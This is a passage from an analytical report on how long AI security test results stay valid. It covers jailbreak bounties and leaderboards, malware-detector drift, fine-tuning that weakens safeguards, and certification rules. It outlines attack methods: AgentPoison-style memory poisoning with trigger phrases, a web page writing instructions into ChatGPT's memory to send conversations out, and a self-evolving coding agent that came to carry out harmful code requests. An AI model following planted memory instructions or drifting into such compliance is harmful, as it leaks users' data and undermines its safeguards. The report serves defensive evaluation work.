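The prototype refused many more requests than later versions, which probably made it harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues tested four later versions on eight questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

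| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap check followed by a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and cost far less to run than the others. Cunningham and colleagues call its robustness the strongest of the four, and it did have the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. But the numbers are small. If it had been as weak as the version in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The expected number of universal jailbreaks would have been 1.1, with none found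 about a third of the time. The production version may well be better, but this test was too short to prove it.

The third row shows how much a finding of no universal jailbreak depends on who took part. No participant in the bounty programme found one for that version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

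The time needed to find a universal jailbreak depends on whether unsuccessful testers' hours are counted, so a critic could cite 27 hours and a supplier 1,500 for the same test. People who found the four universal jailbreaks in the first row reported spending 27 hours each on average, which excludes the time of everyone who tried and failed. Testers of the production version made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, 695,000 attempts would take about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours of collective work per universal jailbreak.

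### What a failed campaign supports

The rule of three applies to hours of attack as well as to trials. If testers spend *n* hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the company can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least *n*/3 hours on average, provided that every hour has the same chance of success.

| Test without a universal jailbreak | Hours of attack | Lower bound on average effort |
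|---|---|---|
| Prototype, best estimate | 4,720 | 1,570 hours |
| Prototype, low estimate | 3,242 | 1,080 hours |
| Production version | 1,736 | 580 hours |

A large group of users could spend that much time quickly. Suppose a model has 15 million users, as many as Copilot had paid seats in early 2026, and one in 10,000 of them spends ten hours a year trying to jailbreak it. Those 1,500 people would spend 15,000 hours a year in total. In six weeks they would spend as many hours as the test of the production version did, and if a universal jailbreak took 580 hours on average, they would find about 26 a year. The flat-prior formula for hours of attack gives a 2% chance that they would find none in five years.

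Most of these users would be less skilled than paid testers, so the true number of discoveries should be lower.

In all these tests, the defender also had an easier task than the email assistant does, because a single extracted message would already be a breach for the company. The tests were meant to rule out a method that works on most requests, since somebody building a weapon needs many correct answers. Participants in the first test extracted some harmful information without finding such a method.

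### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measures attack effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared the safeguards of leading models under the same attacks. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

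Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains, including biology and cyberattacks. Combinations that worked on at least half the requests in a domain were tested on 24 more, and those that passed this second stage were tested on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one domain.

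| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The ranking is probably the most reliable part of the result, because every model faced the same attacks and the order stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed the assumptions behind their cost estimates. The absolute prices are less reliable, because an attacker who knows what to try would pay much less than the figures in the last column. When the expert chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

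The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack, not the amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. It comes from the rule of three and is a third of what it would cost to work through all the candidates under the report's cost model. A lucky attacker would pay less than the average. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have an even chance of success after spending about $9,800 and a 7% chance within the first $1,000.

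The bound is also nearly useless for comparing strong models, because it reflects how far FAR.AI searched. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all four received the same bound of $14,200. By the rule of three, 1,000 random failures are compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million.

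Errors by the automatic graders could have hidden some successes, and may explain some of the zeros in biology. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the 33% rate applied equally to every attack, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the required 75%. The rate must have varied somewhat, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

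FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The full report supports a weaker claim. It gives $58 as the average cost of an attack that works in at least one domain, and none of those on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. The announcement is more careful about the two strong models, warning that their result is "not a certificate of safety".

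### What the leaderboard's attacks left out

FAR.AI's leaderboard used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated method of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences.

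Other testers have broken both of the OpenAI models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI's later failure to break GPT-5.5 could mean that the update worked, or that FAR.AI's attacks were weaker than the Institute's.

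The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is similar but less direct. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, describes OpenAI's own safety report on the model. According to the post, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, and OpenAI says it reproduced and countered each one. FAR.AI tested the released version, so its clean result may again partly reflect those fixes. But the Institute found a new jailbreak in every round, which suggests that countering the reported ones did not remove the underlying weakness.

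Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in the models' tasks. FAR.AI tested the models only in conversation, whereas the Institute's attacks on both models also succeeded during long tasks with tools. The Institute's setting is closer to that of the email assistant, which reads files and sends messages, but the attacker in those tests was the user. For attacks that arrive in an outsider's email, the prompt injection results from Nasr and colleagues and from LLMail-Inject are better evidence than these jailbreak tests.

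### What open bounties add

A commissioned test ends after a few weeks and covers one version. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who report a flaw, and if it stays open, it lets people with new ideas test the version customers are using. A successful report also gives the supplier a specific flaw to repair.

The absence of reports is much harder to interpret. Suppose a supplier offers $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that takes 580 hours to find on average. That is about $26 an hour, with a good chance of earning nothing. Skilled testers can earn more elsewhere, so they may never try, and the supplier may mistake the lack of reports for security. A criminal who expects to make $1 million from the same flaw has much more reason to look for it.

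Companies' rules for reporting jailbreaks can also keep testers away or keep their findings secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants had to be accepted and sign confidentiality agreements that covered flaws even after they were fixed. Both companies graded the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

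Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has some interest in more outside testing. But several of these restrictions appear in the companies' own rules. Because of them, when a supplier says nobody has claimed its reward, a buyer cannot tell whether nobody succeeded, the supplier rejected a report, or the best testers refused to sign. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes to run all year, under published grading criteria, with confidentiality that ends after a repair or a fixed period. They also propose an independent body to grade reports and publish how many jailbreaks people find and how long repairs take.

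The US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch after an alleged jailbreak that was limited to cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme for such jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement. The programme pays nothing, though, so it may attract fewer hours of work than a paid bounty. A supplier of the email assistant would do better to publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many reports it rejected, along with the number of rewards it paid.

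### How long a test result lasts

FAR.AI's schedule shows how quickly these results go out of date. In the week of 29 June 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the newest models available from four companies. Two weeks later, three of those companies had newer ones, and FAR.AI had to test again. By 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra, the successor to one of those newer models.

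A new model may be more or less secure than the one it replaces. In biology, expert choice found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. A company whose assistant moved from one version to the other could not have predicted either change from the old result.

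Freezing the model would not keep a security test result current either, because attacks change. Nasr and colleagues used different attacks to break twelve defences that had not changed since their developers tested them.

Attack experiments can still support a narrow claim, such as "testers with this access spent 1,736 hours on this version and did not find a universal jailbreak". To apply such claims to a five-year contract, the company would need a new test whenever the supplier changed the model or a stronger attack appeared. Each test would cover only the attacks its testers tried.

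## AI systems followed through use and change

A red-team test covers one version of a system on one date. Showing that security lasts requires repeated measurement after release, which hardly anyone has done for language models. Researchers have tracked malware detectors for much longer. These are also learned systems whose opponents adapt to them, and because archives keep dated copies of apps, researchers can test an old detector on software from any later year. In the largest of these tests, a detector left without updates missed about half of new malware within three years.

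### Tests that borrow from the future

A malware classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless programs and labels new ones. On Android phones, it may look at the permissions an app requests and the phone functions it uses. Concept drift occurs because malware authors change their programs to avoid detection and ordinary developers change theirs as Android changes. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting loss of accuracy *time decay*.

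Most published tests could not reveal this decay because researchers usually shuffled all their apps, divided them into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. A classifier could therefore train on apps from 2016 and be tested on one from 2014, whereas in real use no future malware is available for training. Malware comes in families of similar apps, so a single later relative in the training data may be enough for the classifier to detect an earlier one.

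Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They scored each by *F1*, which combines the share of malware the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. With shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

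The proportion of malware in a test can distort the score just as badly. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 10% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.64. If 900 are malware, it raises 810 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and F1 rises to 0.94 although the classifier is the same. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.30 when malware made up a realistic 10% of the test and 0.96 when it made up 90%.

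The same distortion can affect the email assistant's filter for hostile messages. If one outside email in 10,000 is hostile and the filter has the error rates above, it will raise about 1,100 false alarms for every attack it catches. But a supplier who tests it on equal numbers of hostile and ordinary emails will report an F1 of 0.9.

### Putting decay into one number

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a measure called *area under time*, which averages a classifier's performance over the period after training. If *f*(*k*) is its score in month *k* and the test lasts *N* months, then

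AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months has neighbouring averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so its area under time is 0.6.

Over 24 months, DREBIN scored 0.58 on this measure and a deep learning classifier scored 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how long the buyer plans to go without an update. The measure also doesn't show how much a classifier's performance declines, which a buyer with a long contract needs to know. A classifier that stays at 0.6 gets the same score as one that sinks from 0.9 to 0.3, but only the first would be much use in the fifth month.

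### Twelve years of Android malware

Two larger datasets extend the record to 2025. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. The researchers trained detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains 858,859 apps from the same years, and the researchers trained only on those from 2013. The first four rows of the table describe one common type of detector that nobody updated after training.

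| Measure | Near the training period | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Haque and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Malware missed, same test | 2% | 51% | 64% |
| Harmless apps flagged, same test | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| F1, Kamol and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| F1 with monthly retraining, Kamol and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Most of the drop in scores came early, and later changes were uneven. In the first dataset, scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again in 2024. On an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, the same type of detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 in its first year of drift and then held steady. A buyer therefore can't use one product's yearly rate of decay to predict another's, or even the same product's over the next few years.

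The third row is more worrying for anyone who relies on complaints to reveal a problem. The detector raised fewer false alarms as it missed more malware, so its users would have had less reason to complain each year. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less than malware did, but Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps moved further from their 2013 pattern. More likely, the detector flags whatever resembles old malware and passes everything unfamiliar, whether harmless or not.

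An experiment by Kamol and colleagues suggests that growing disagreement between detectors may be a warning sign. They trained three detectors on the same apps, one using each app's declared features, one its behaviour when run and one the structure of its code. In 2014 the three agreed well, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By 2024 their agreement was below zero. A company with two different mail filters could track how often they disagree without knowing which one is right.

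The first dataset contains only 794 malware samples from 2024 and 23 from 2025. A shortage of malware lowers F1 by itself, so the share of malware missed is the better measure of decay. The second dataset is hardly an independent check, because many of the same researchers drew it from the same archive. They also discarded over 40% of the apps they collected because at least one analysis tool failed on them. Those apps may include malware built to resist analysis, so the true decay could be worse.

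### What retraining recovers

Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of keeping a classifier up to date. Each month, they labelled the 1% of new apps that DREBIN classified with the least confidence and retrained it on them. This raised its area under time from 0.58 to 0.71 and took 709 labels over two years. Labelling all 71,988 new apps raised it to 0.82, so labelling 1% of them gave more than half the improvement. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, the 709 apps take about nine days and the full set takes about 900, longer than the two years the apps cover.

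Some retraining methods also work much better than others. The method by Chen, Ding and Wagner in the last row of the table learned from 400 newly labelled apps every month and still fell to 0.71. CADE, another method for coping with drift, fell from 0.92 to 0.21 on the same data, below the detector that nobody had updated, though it had scored 0.89 on the older dataset. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. A supplier's statement that it retrains its filter every month is therefore weak evidence of security unless the supplier also publishes the filter's scores on each following month's attacks.

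Even an honest supplier will get those scores late. Antivirus companies revise their verdicts, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the verdicts take about a year to settle. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the apps from 2017 that they had labelled as malware, about 5% no longer counted as malware. The delay could be longer for hostile email, because a successful attack may be discovered only when somebody investigates a leak.

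### Jailbreaks across model versions

Early studies tracked attacks on ChatGPT through its first year. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for over 100 days. The researchers tested the prompts only at certain points, so the oldest one may not have worked throughout the 240 days it circulated.

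They also compared successive versions of GPT-3.5. After an update in November 2023, about 70% of the prompts worked less than one time in ten. But when they reworded a tenth of the best remaining prompt, its success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The update had made the model much better at refusing the prompts in circulation but less good at refusing new versions of them.

A company's updates can also strengthen one of its models while weakening another, so testing one doesn't show how the other has changed. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same sensitive questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023. The share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. Under a well-known jailbreak, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

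All these models are old, and the newest models resist attack far better. But Abdelnabi and colleagues found after the LLMail-Inject contest that old techniques still sometimes work when reworded.

### Customers who retrain the model

Many customers also change a model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on their own examples to suit their work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues tested how this affects a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from about 2% to 89%.

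Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the same model's safeguards. After training on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it carried out about 32% of harmful requests, compared with 5.5% before. This second result matters more to the company with the email assistant, because fine-tuning the assistant on several thousand of the company's polite letters, to teach it the house style, could weaken its safeguards without an attacker's help. The study measured harmful answers rather than prompt injection, so the size of that risk is unknown.

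### Repairs that later updates undo

A provider that trains its model on each newly reported attack hopes to collect repairs over time. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this succeeds. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks and, in every round of testing, each attack still open has a chance of at least ε of being found. Suppose also that every attack found is repaired by the next round and stays repaired. An attack then remains open after *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*, so the chance that any of them remains is at most

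*N*(1 − ε)^*t*

With 1,000 attacks and a 10% chance of finding each one in a given week, the defender can be 95% sure of having closed them all after 99 weeks. If the weekly chance is only 1%, it takes 990 weeks, or 19 years.

The calculation depends on repairs lasting. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a provider may keep a test for an old attack on file long after the defence has begun to fail it. Suppose that each repaired attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working again in any given week. The number of open attacks then settles where weekly repairs equal weekly relapses:

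0.1 × *V* = 0.001 × (1,000 − *V*)

which gives *V* ≈ 10. About ten of the 1,000 attacks are open at any time, however long the provider continues, and the attacker needs one. Even with perfect repairs, the list of attacks may not be finite. Majumdar and Chavan show that if longer conversations keep making new attacks possible, every particular attack is eventually repaired, yet there may never be a day on which all of them are.

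How much a trained system forgets as it is updated depends on the task. Haque and colleagues trained a neural network year by year to recognise 154 families of malware. When it was trained only on each new year's samples, its average F1 was 0.13 by 2024, while a network retrained on all the years together scored 0.82. Adding 200 old samples to each of the first network's updates made no difference. The gap was much smaller, 0.83 against 0.88, in the simpler task of telling malware from harmless apps. A language-model assistant could probably keep its general resistance to instructions in email through many updates and still lose its defence against one particular trick.

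### Memories and self-made changes

Many assistants also keep notes between sessions, so an attacker may need to plant a false note only once. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that such notes can become "silently authoritative", because the system later treats them as established knowledge and nobody remembers where they came from. Chhabra and colleagues add that a long chat history can shift an agent's behaviour even without an attack.

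Zhaorun Chen, Zhen Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a deliberate version of this attack in *AgentPoison*. They planted entries in the memories or reference databases of three kinds of agent, designed so that an agent would retrieve and follow them when a request contained a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although less than 0.1% of the stored entries were planted, and the agents' performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. In an archive of 100,000 emails, 0.1% is 100 messages, which an outsider could send in an afternoon. The company would have no obvious reason to look for them, because the agent's ordinary work would barely change.

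Planting a memory has also worked against a real product. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to write instructions into ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the Mac app send every later conversation to his server. OpenAI closed the channel that carried the data out. Testing the assistant with an empty memory would have missed this attack.

Some agents change themselves further by storing what worked in past tasks and reusing it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined a coding agent that learned this way. The agent refused about 99% of requests for harmful code before it had stored any experience and about 54% afterwards. The share it carried out successfully rose from less than 1% to about 21%. Nobody had attacked the agent or altered the underlying model. A likely reason is that the stored experience consisted of completed tasks,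 so the agent had many examples of doing what it was asked and few of declining.

The experiments on fine-tuning, memory and self-modification compare a system before and after one kind of change, usually over days. They show that each change can weaken safeguards, but they don't measure how often this happens in products, where providers may notice and correct it, or how several such changes add up over five years.

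### Why long records are missing

Long records are lacking partly because models don't stay in service long enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it was due to leave ChatGPT in October. At six months per model, a five-year contract would span ten models. A researcher could follow one downloadable model for five years on a private machine, but few companies use such a copy for their email, and few attackers would bother to target it.

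Limited access to logs is another obstacle. The provider can see what the model read and wrote, while the company can see what left its mail server and which messages were confidential. An investigator needs both sets of records to recognise a leak. The company has good reason not to hand over its correspondence, and the provider gains little by publishing a count of its own failures. Malware researchers avoid this problem because the apps they study are public.

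The breaches may also be hard to see. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most serious failures of AI systems in use tend to look like ordinary work and to be spread over several components, each of which behaves plausibly. They also expect people to check a system less as their good experiences with it add up, so that reliance grows faster than the evidence for it. An employee who has read 2,000 faultless drafts, for example, is unlikely to study the next one closely. They present no new data, but the malware detector whose false alarms fell as it got worse fits their description of failures that look like ordinary work.

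### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose the company notices one breach in ten. If one breach occurs during the year, there is a 90% chance that nobody reports anything. With three breaches, the chance of no report is 0.9³, or 73%, and with ten it is still 35%.

Now take a manager who begins the year thinking it equally likely that there will be no breach or exactly one. After twelve months without a report, the probability that there was none is

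0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

The company noticed no breaches all year, yet this changed the manager's belief by only three percentage points. The same result would have settled the question if the company noticed every breach.

The same correction applies to the earlier formulas. By the rule of three, a year without reports is compatible with up to three expected reports a year, and therefore with up to 30 expected breaches. In the flat-prior formula, a year without reports counts as a tenth of a year known to be free of breaches. Five years without reports therefore count as half a year, and the chance of five more years without a breach is 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or 9%, compared with 50% if monitoring were perfect.

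This still assumes that every breach has the same one-in-ten chance of discovery. Real monitoring probably catches most clumsy attacks and no careful ones. If so, any number of years without a detected breach is no evidence that careful attackers have failed.

A company can measure how well its monitoring works by staging leaks. It could have the assistant send 20 marked but harmless documents to an outside address the company controls, without telling the people who watch the logs. If they notice two, the detection rate is about 10%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The staged leaks should imitate the quietest known attacks, or the measured rate will be too high.

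Comparing two separate sets of logs gives another estimate of how many breaches went undetected. Ecologists use the same method to count animals when they cannot catch them all. Suppose the company finds 12 breaches in its logs and the provider finds 10 in its own, with 4 in both. The provider found 4 of the company's 12, which suggests that it finds about a third of all breaches. Its 10 would then be a third of 30. Together they found 18, so about 12 went undetected. If some attacks are missing from both sets of logs for the same reason, the true number is higher.

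### What a proper study would record

A study of the email assistant over several years would have to separate changes in the system from changes in the attacks. That requires a stored copy of the assistant as it was at the start, with its model, instructions, filters, permissions and memory, and a dated collection of attacks. The researchers could then run four tests:

| | Attacks from the first year | Attacks from the third year |
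|---|---|---|
| Assistant as it was in the first year | Security at the start | What attackers have learned since |
| Assistant as it is in the third year | Whether old repairs still hold | Security now |

Published studies cover parts of this table. Malware researchers have tested old detectors on new attacks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues ran old attacks on new models. Once a provider has withdrawn the model behind a commercial assistant, outside researchers can't complete the top row unless the provider keeps a copy and lets them use it.

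Each year's attacks should include new ones written by people who know the current defences, with a record of the hours they spent. Otherwise a falling success rate may only mean that the testers ran out of ideas. Pendlebury and colleagues' work implies that the supplier must not tune the assistant on attacks from a later period than the one it reports on. Hostile messages should make up roughly the same share of the test mail as they do of real mail.

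For the assistant in daily use, the researchers would log every change to it, the amount of outside mail it handled, and the results of the staged leaks. They would also need to record when each breach began, when somebody noticed it, and when the repair took effect. These dates must be kept separate because, as Majumdar and Chavan's calculations show, faster repair can shorten a breach without making one any less likely.

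Researchers must also decide how to count systems that are withdrawn during the study. If a provider replaces a model after six months without a known breach, the model counts as having survived for six months, and its security after that is unknown. Medical researchers treat patients who leave a trial early in the same way. Counting the withdrawn model as a success would reward providers for replacing their products before anyone had time to break them, and excluding such models would discard most of the existing data.

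## Certificates, support periods and assurance cases

A company that signs a five-year contract for the email assistant has to rely on evidence that covers much shorter periods. A red team may have attacked one version for a month, and an auditor may have checked the file labels on a single day. To deal with this, certification bodies put end dates on their certificates, legislators require manufacturers to keep repairing what they sell, and engineers write down in advance which events would make a piece of evidence worthless.

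### What a certificate covers

The *Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how the vendor first writes a *security target*, which sets out the product's security requirements, and gathers evidence that the product meets them. A private laboratory then checks that evidence, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. According to Patel's *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations go wrong, a national body then reviews the laboratory's work. Patel, a former evaluator, says evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

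The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and only the parts inside a boundary the vendor has drawn. A product can therefore be certified even if nobody examined its most popular features. The vendor can also list a security function as an assumption about the product's surroundings instead of having it evaluated. For example, the supplier of the email assistant could get its mail filter certified on the assumption that the language model never reveals secrets. The certificate would be accurate, but the company would learn little from it about leaks.

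The search for vulnerabilities is narrower than a buyer might expect. Patel explains that in evaluations of the American type, evaluators search public sources for known flaws that might affect the product, then test whether it has them. They assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The standard cannot prescribe steps for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers defeated one certified card PIN entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

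### How evaluators rate an attack

Stricter evaluations assume stronger attackers. Evaluators measure an attacker's strength as *attack potential*. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists five factors: the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. Evaluators use the standard's evaluation manual to assign points to each factor, then add them up.

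Suppose the easiest attack on the email assistant takes an expert three months. A new AI tool then lets a less skilled person do it in a week.

| Factor | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 (three months) | 1 (one week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 0 (anyone can send email) | 0 (anyone can send email) |
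| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

The weakest attacker the standard considers can carry out an attack that scores below 10, and a product open to such an attack fails at every level. With a lowest score of 16, the assistant would resist the attackers assumed at the third of the five levels of vulnerability analysis. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EU's certification scheme, labels levels 1 and 2 "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 "high" (Article 4). The tool would therefore take the assistant from level 3, the lowest level labelled "high", to failing at every level, although nobody had changed the assistant.

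### Five years, with conditions

Under Article 12 of the EU scheme, a certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. Article 9 requires the vendor to sell products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. If the vendor changes the product, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. The certificate stands after a minor change, but the laboratory has to evaluate the product again after a major one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may reduce the assurance expressed in the certificate, and its examples include repairing an exploitable vulnerability.

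That rule could discourage repairs. Patel describes how customers must choose between installing a patch, which takes them off the certified version, and staying on a certified version with a known flaw. Annex IV of the EU scheme addresses this problem by allowing a vendor to release a patch for a critical flaw immediately and submit it for evaluation within five working days, provided the laboratory has already examined the vendor's patching procedure.

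Annex IV also provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when the threats to it change. The laboratory repeats the affected parts of its work, especially the vulnerability analysis, and the certification body then confirms, replaces or withdraws the certificate. But this happens only if the vendor or the certification body decides it is necessary, and no particular event compels them to do it. A certificate issued before attackers became much more capable could therefore stay in force for years afterwards. National authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose at random, each certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked within five years, but they are supposed to concentrate on the riskier ones.

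A language model fits this scheme badly. Under Article 35, the certification body must withdraw a certificate if the product has a vulnerability that attackers of the assumed strength can exploit and that nobody can remedy. A model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads may be such a vulnerability, unless other software stops it from causing harm. Patel adds that the American approach depends on lists, such as the encryption methods a device supports, which an evaluator can test one at a time. A model's behaviour can't be listed this way, and it is unclear how to write a requirement for it. An evaluation may also take longer than the six months or so that some models stay in service.

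### What became of certified products

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) compared all 5,356 certificates on the Common Criteria website with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found known vulnerabilities in 362 of the certified products, or 7%, and 59% of those vulnerabilities became public after certification. The true share of affected products must be higher, because the researchers' software could match only 684 certificates to a product name in the database. Of those, 53% had a vulnerability, but this probably overstates the problem, since products tend to enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in them.

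The overall certification level of products had practically no correlation with their number of vulnerabilities (rank correlation −0.02). If stricter evaluation led to more secure products, those certified at higher levels should have had fewer. Their vulnerabilities did tend to be less severe (−0.28), but certification level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranked severity.

The study does not show whether certification improves security, because it did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look, as the comparison of Firefox with OpenBSD showed. Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of most of the analysis because their makers rarely use the public database. Strict evaluation has missed flaws in smartcards too. Infineon's chips were certified at high levels when researchers found that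 the keys the chips generated could be worked out. This flaw, known as ROCA, affected Estonia's national identity cards.

The certification process also seems to respond slowly to known flaws. Of 43 certificates that ended within a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability, so published flaws are apparently not the usual reason certificates end early. Three years after its product was certified, one vendor issued an update to fix three flaws that had been public before certification. A buyer can use a certificate to learn what a laboratory examined, but the certificate's level is a poor predictor of how many flaws people will find later.

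### Duties that last as long as the product

Some recent laws regulate what a manufacturer does after the sale. These are the main duties that bear on security over time:

| Rule | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years | From 11 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Give warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix | Since 11 September 2026 |
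| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Keep high-risk AI systems accurate, robust and secure throughout their life | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | As for Article 15 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manage vehicle security from development until after production, and report on monitoring at least once a year | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |

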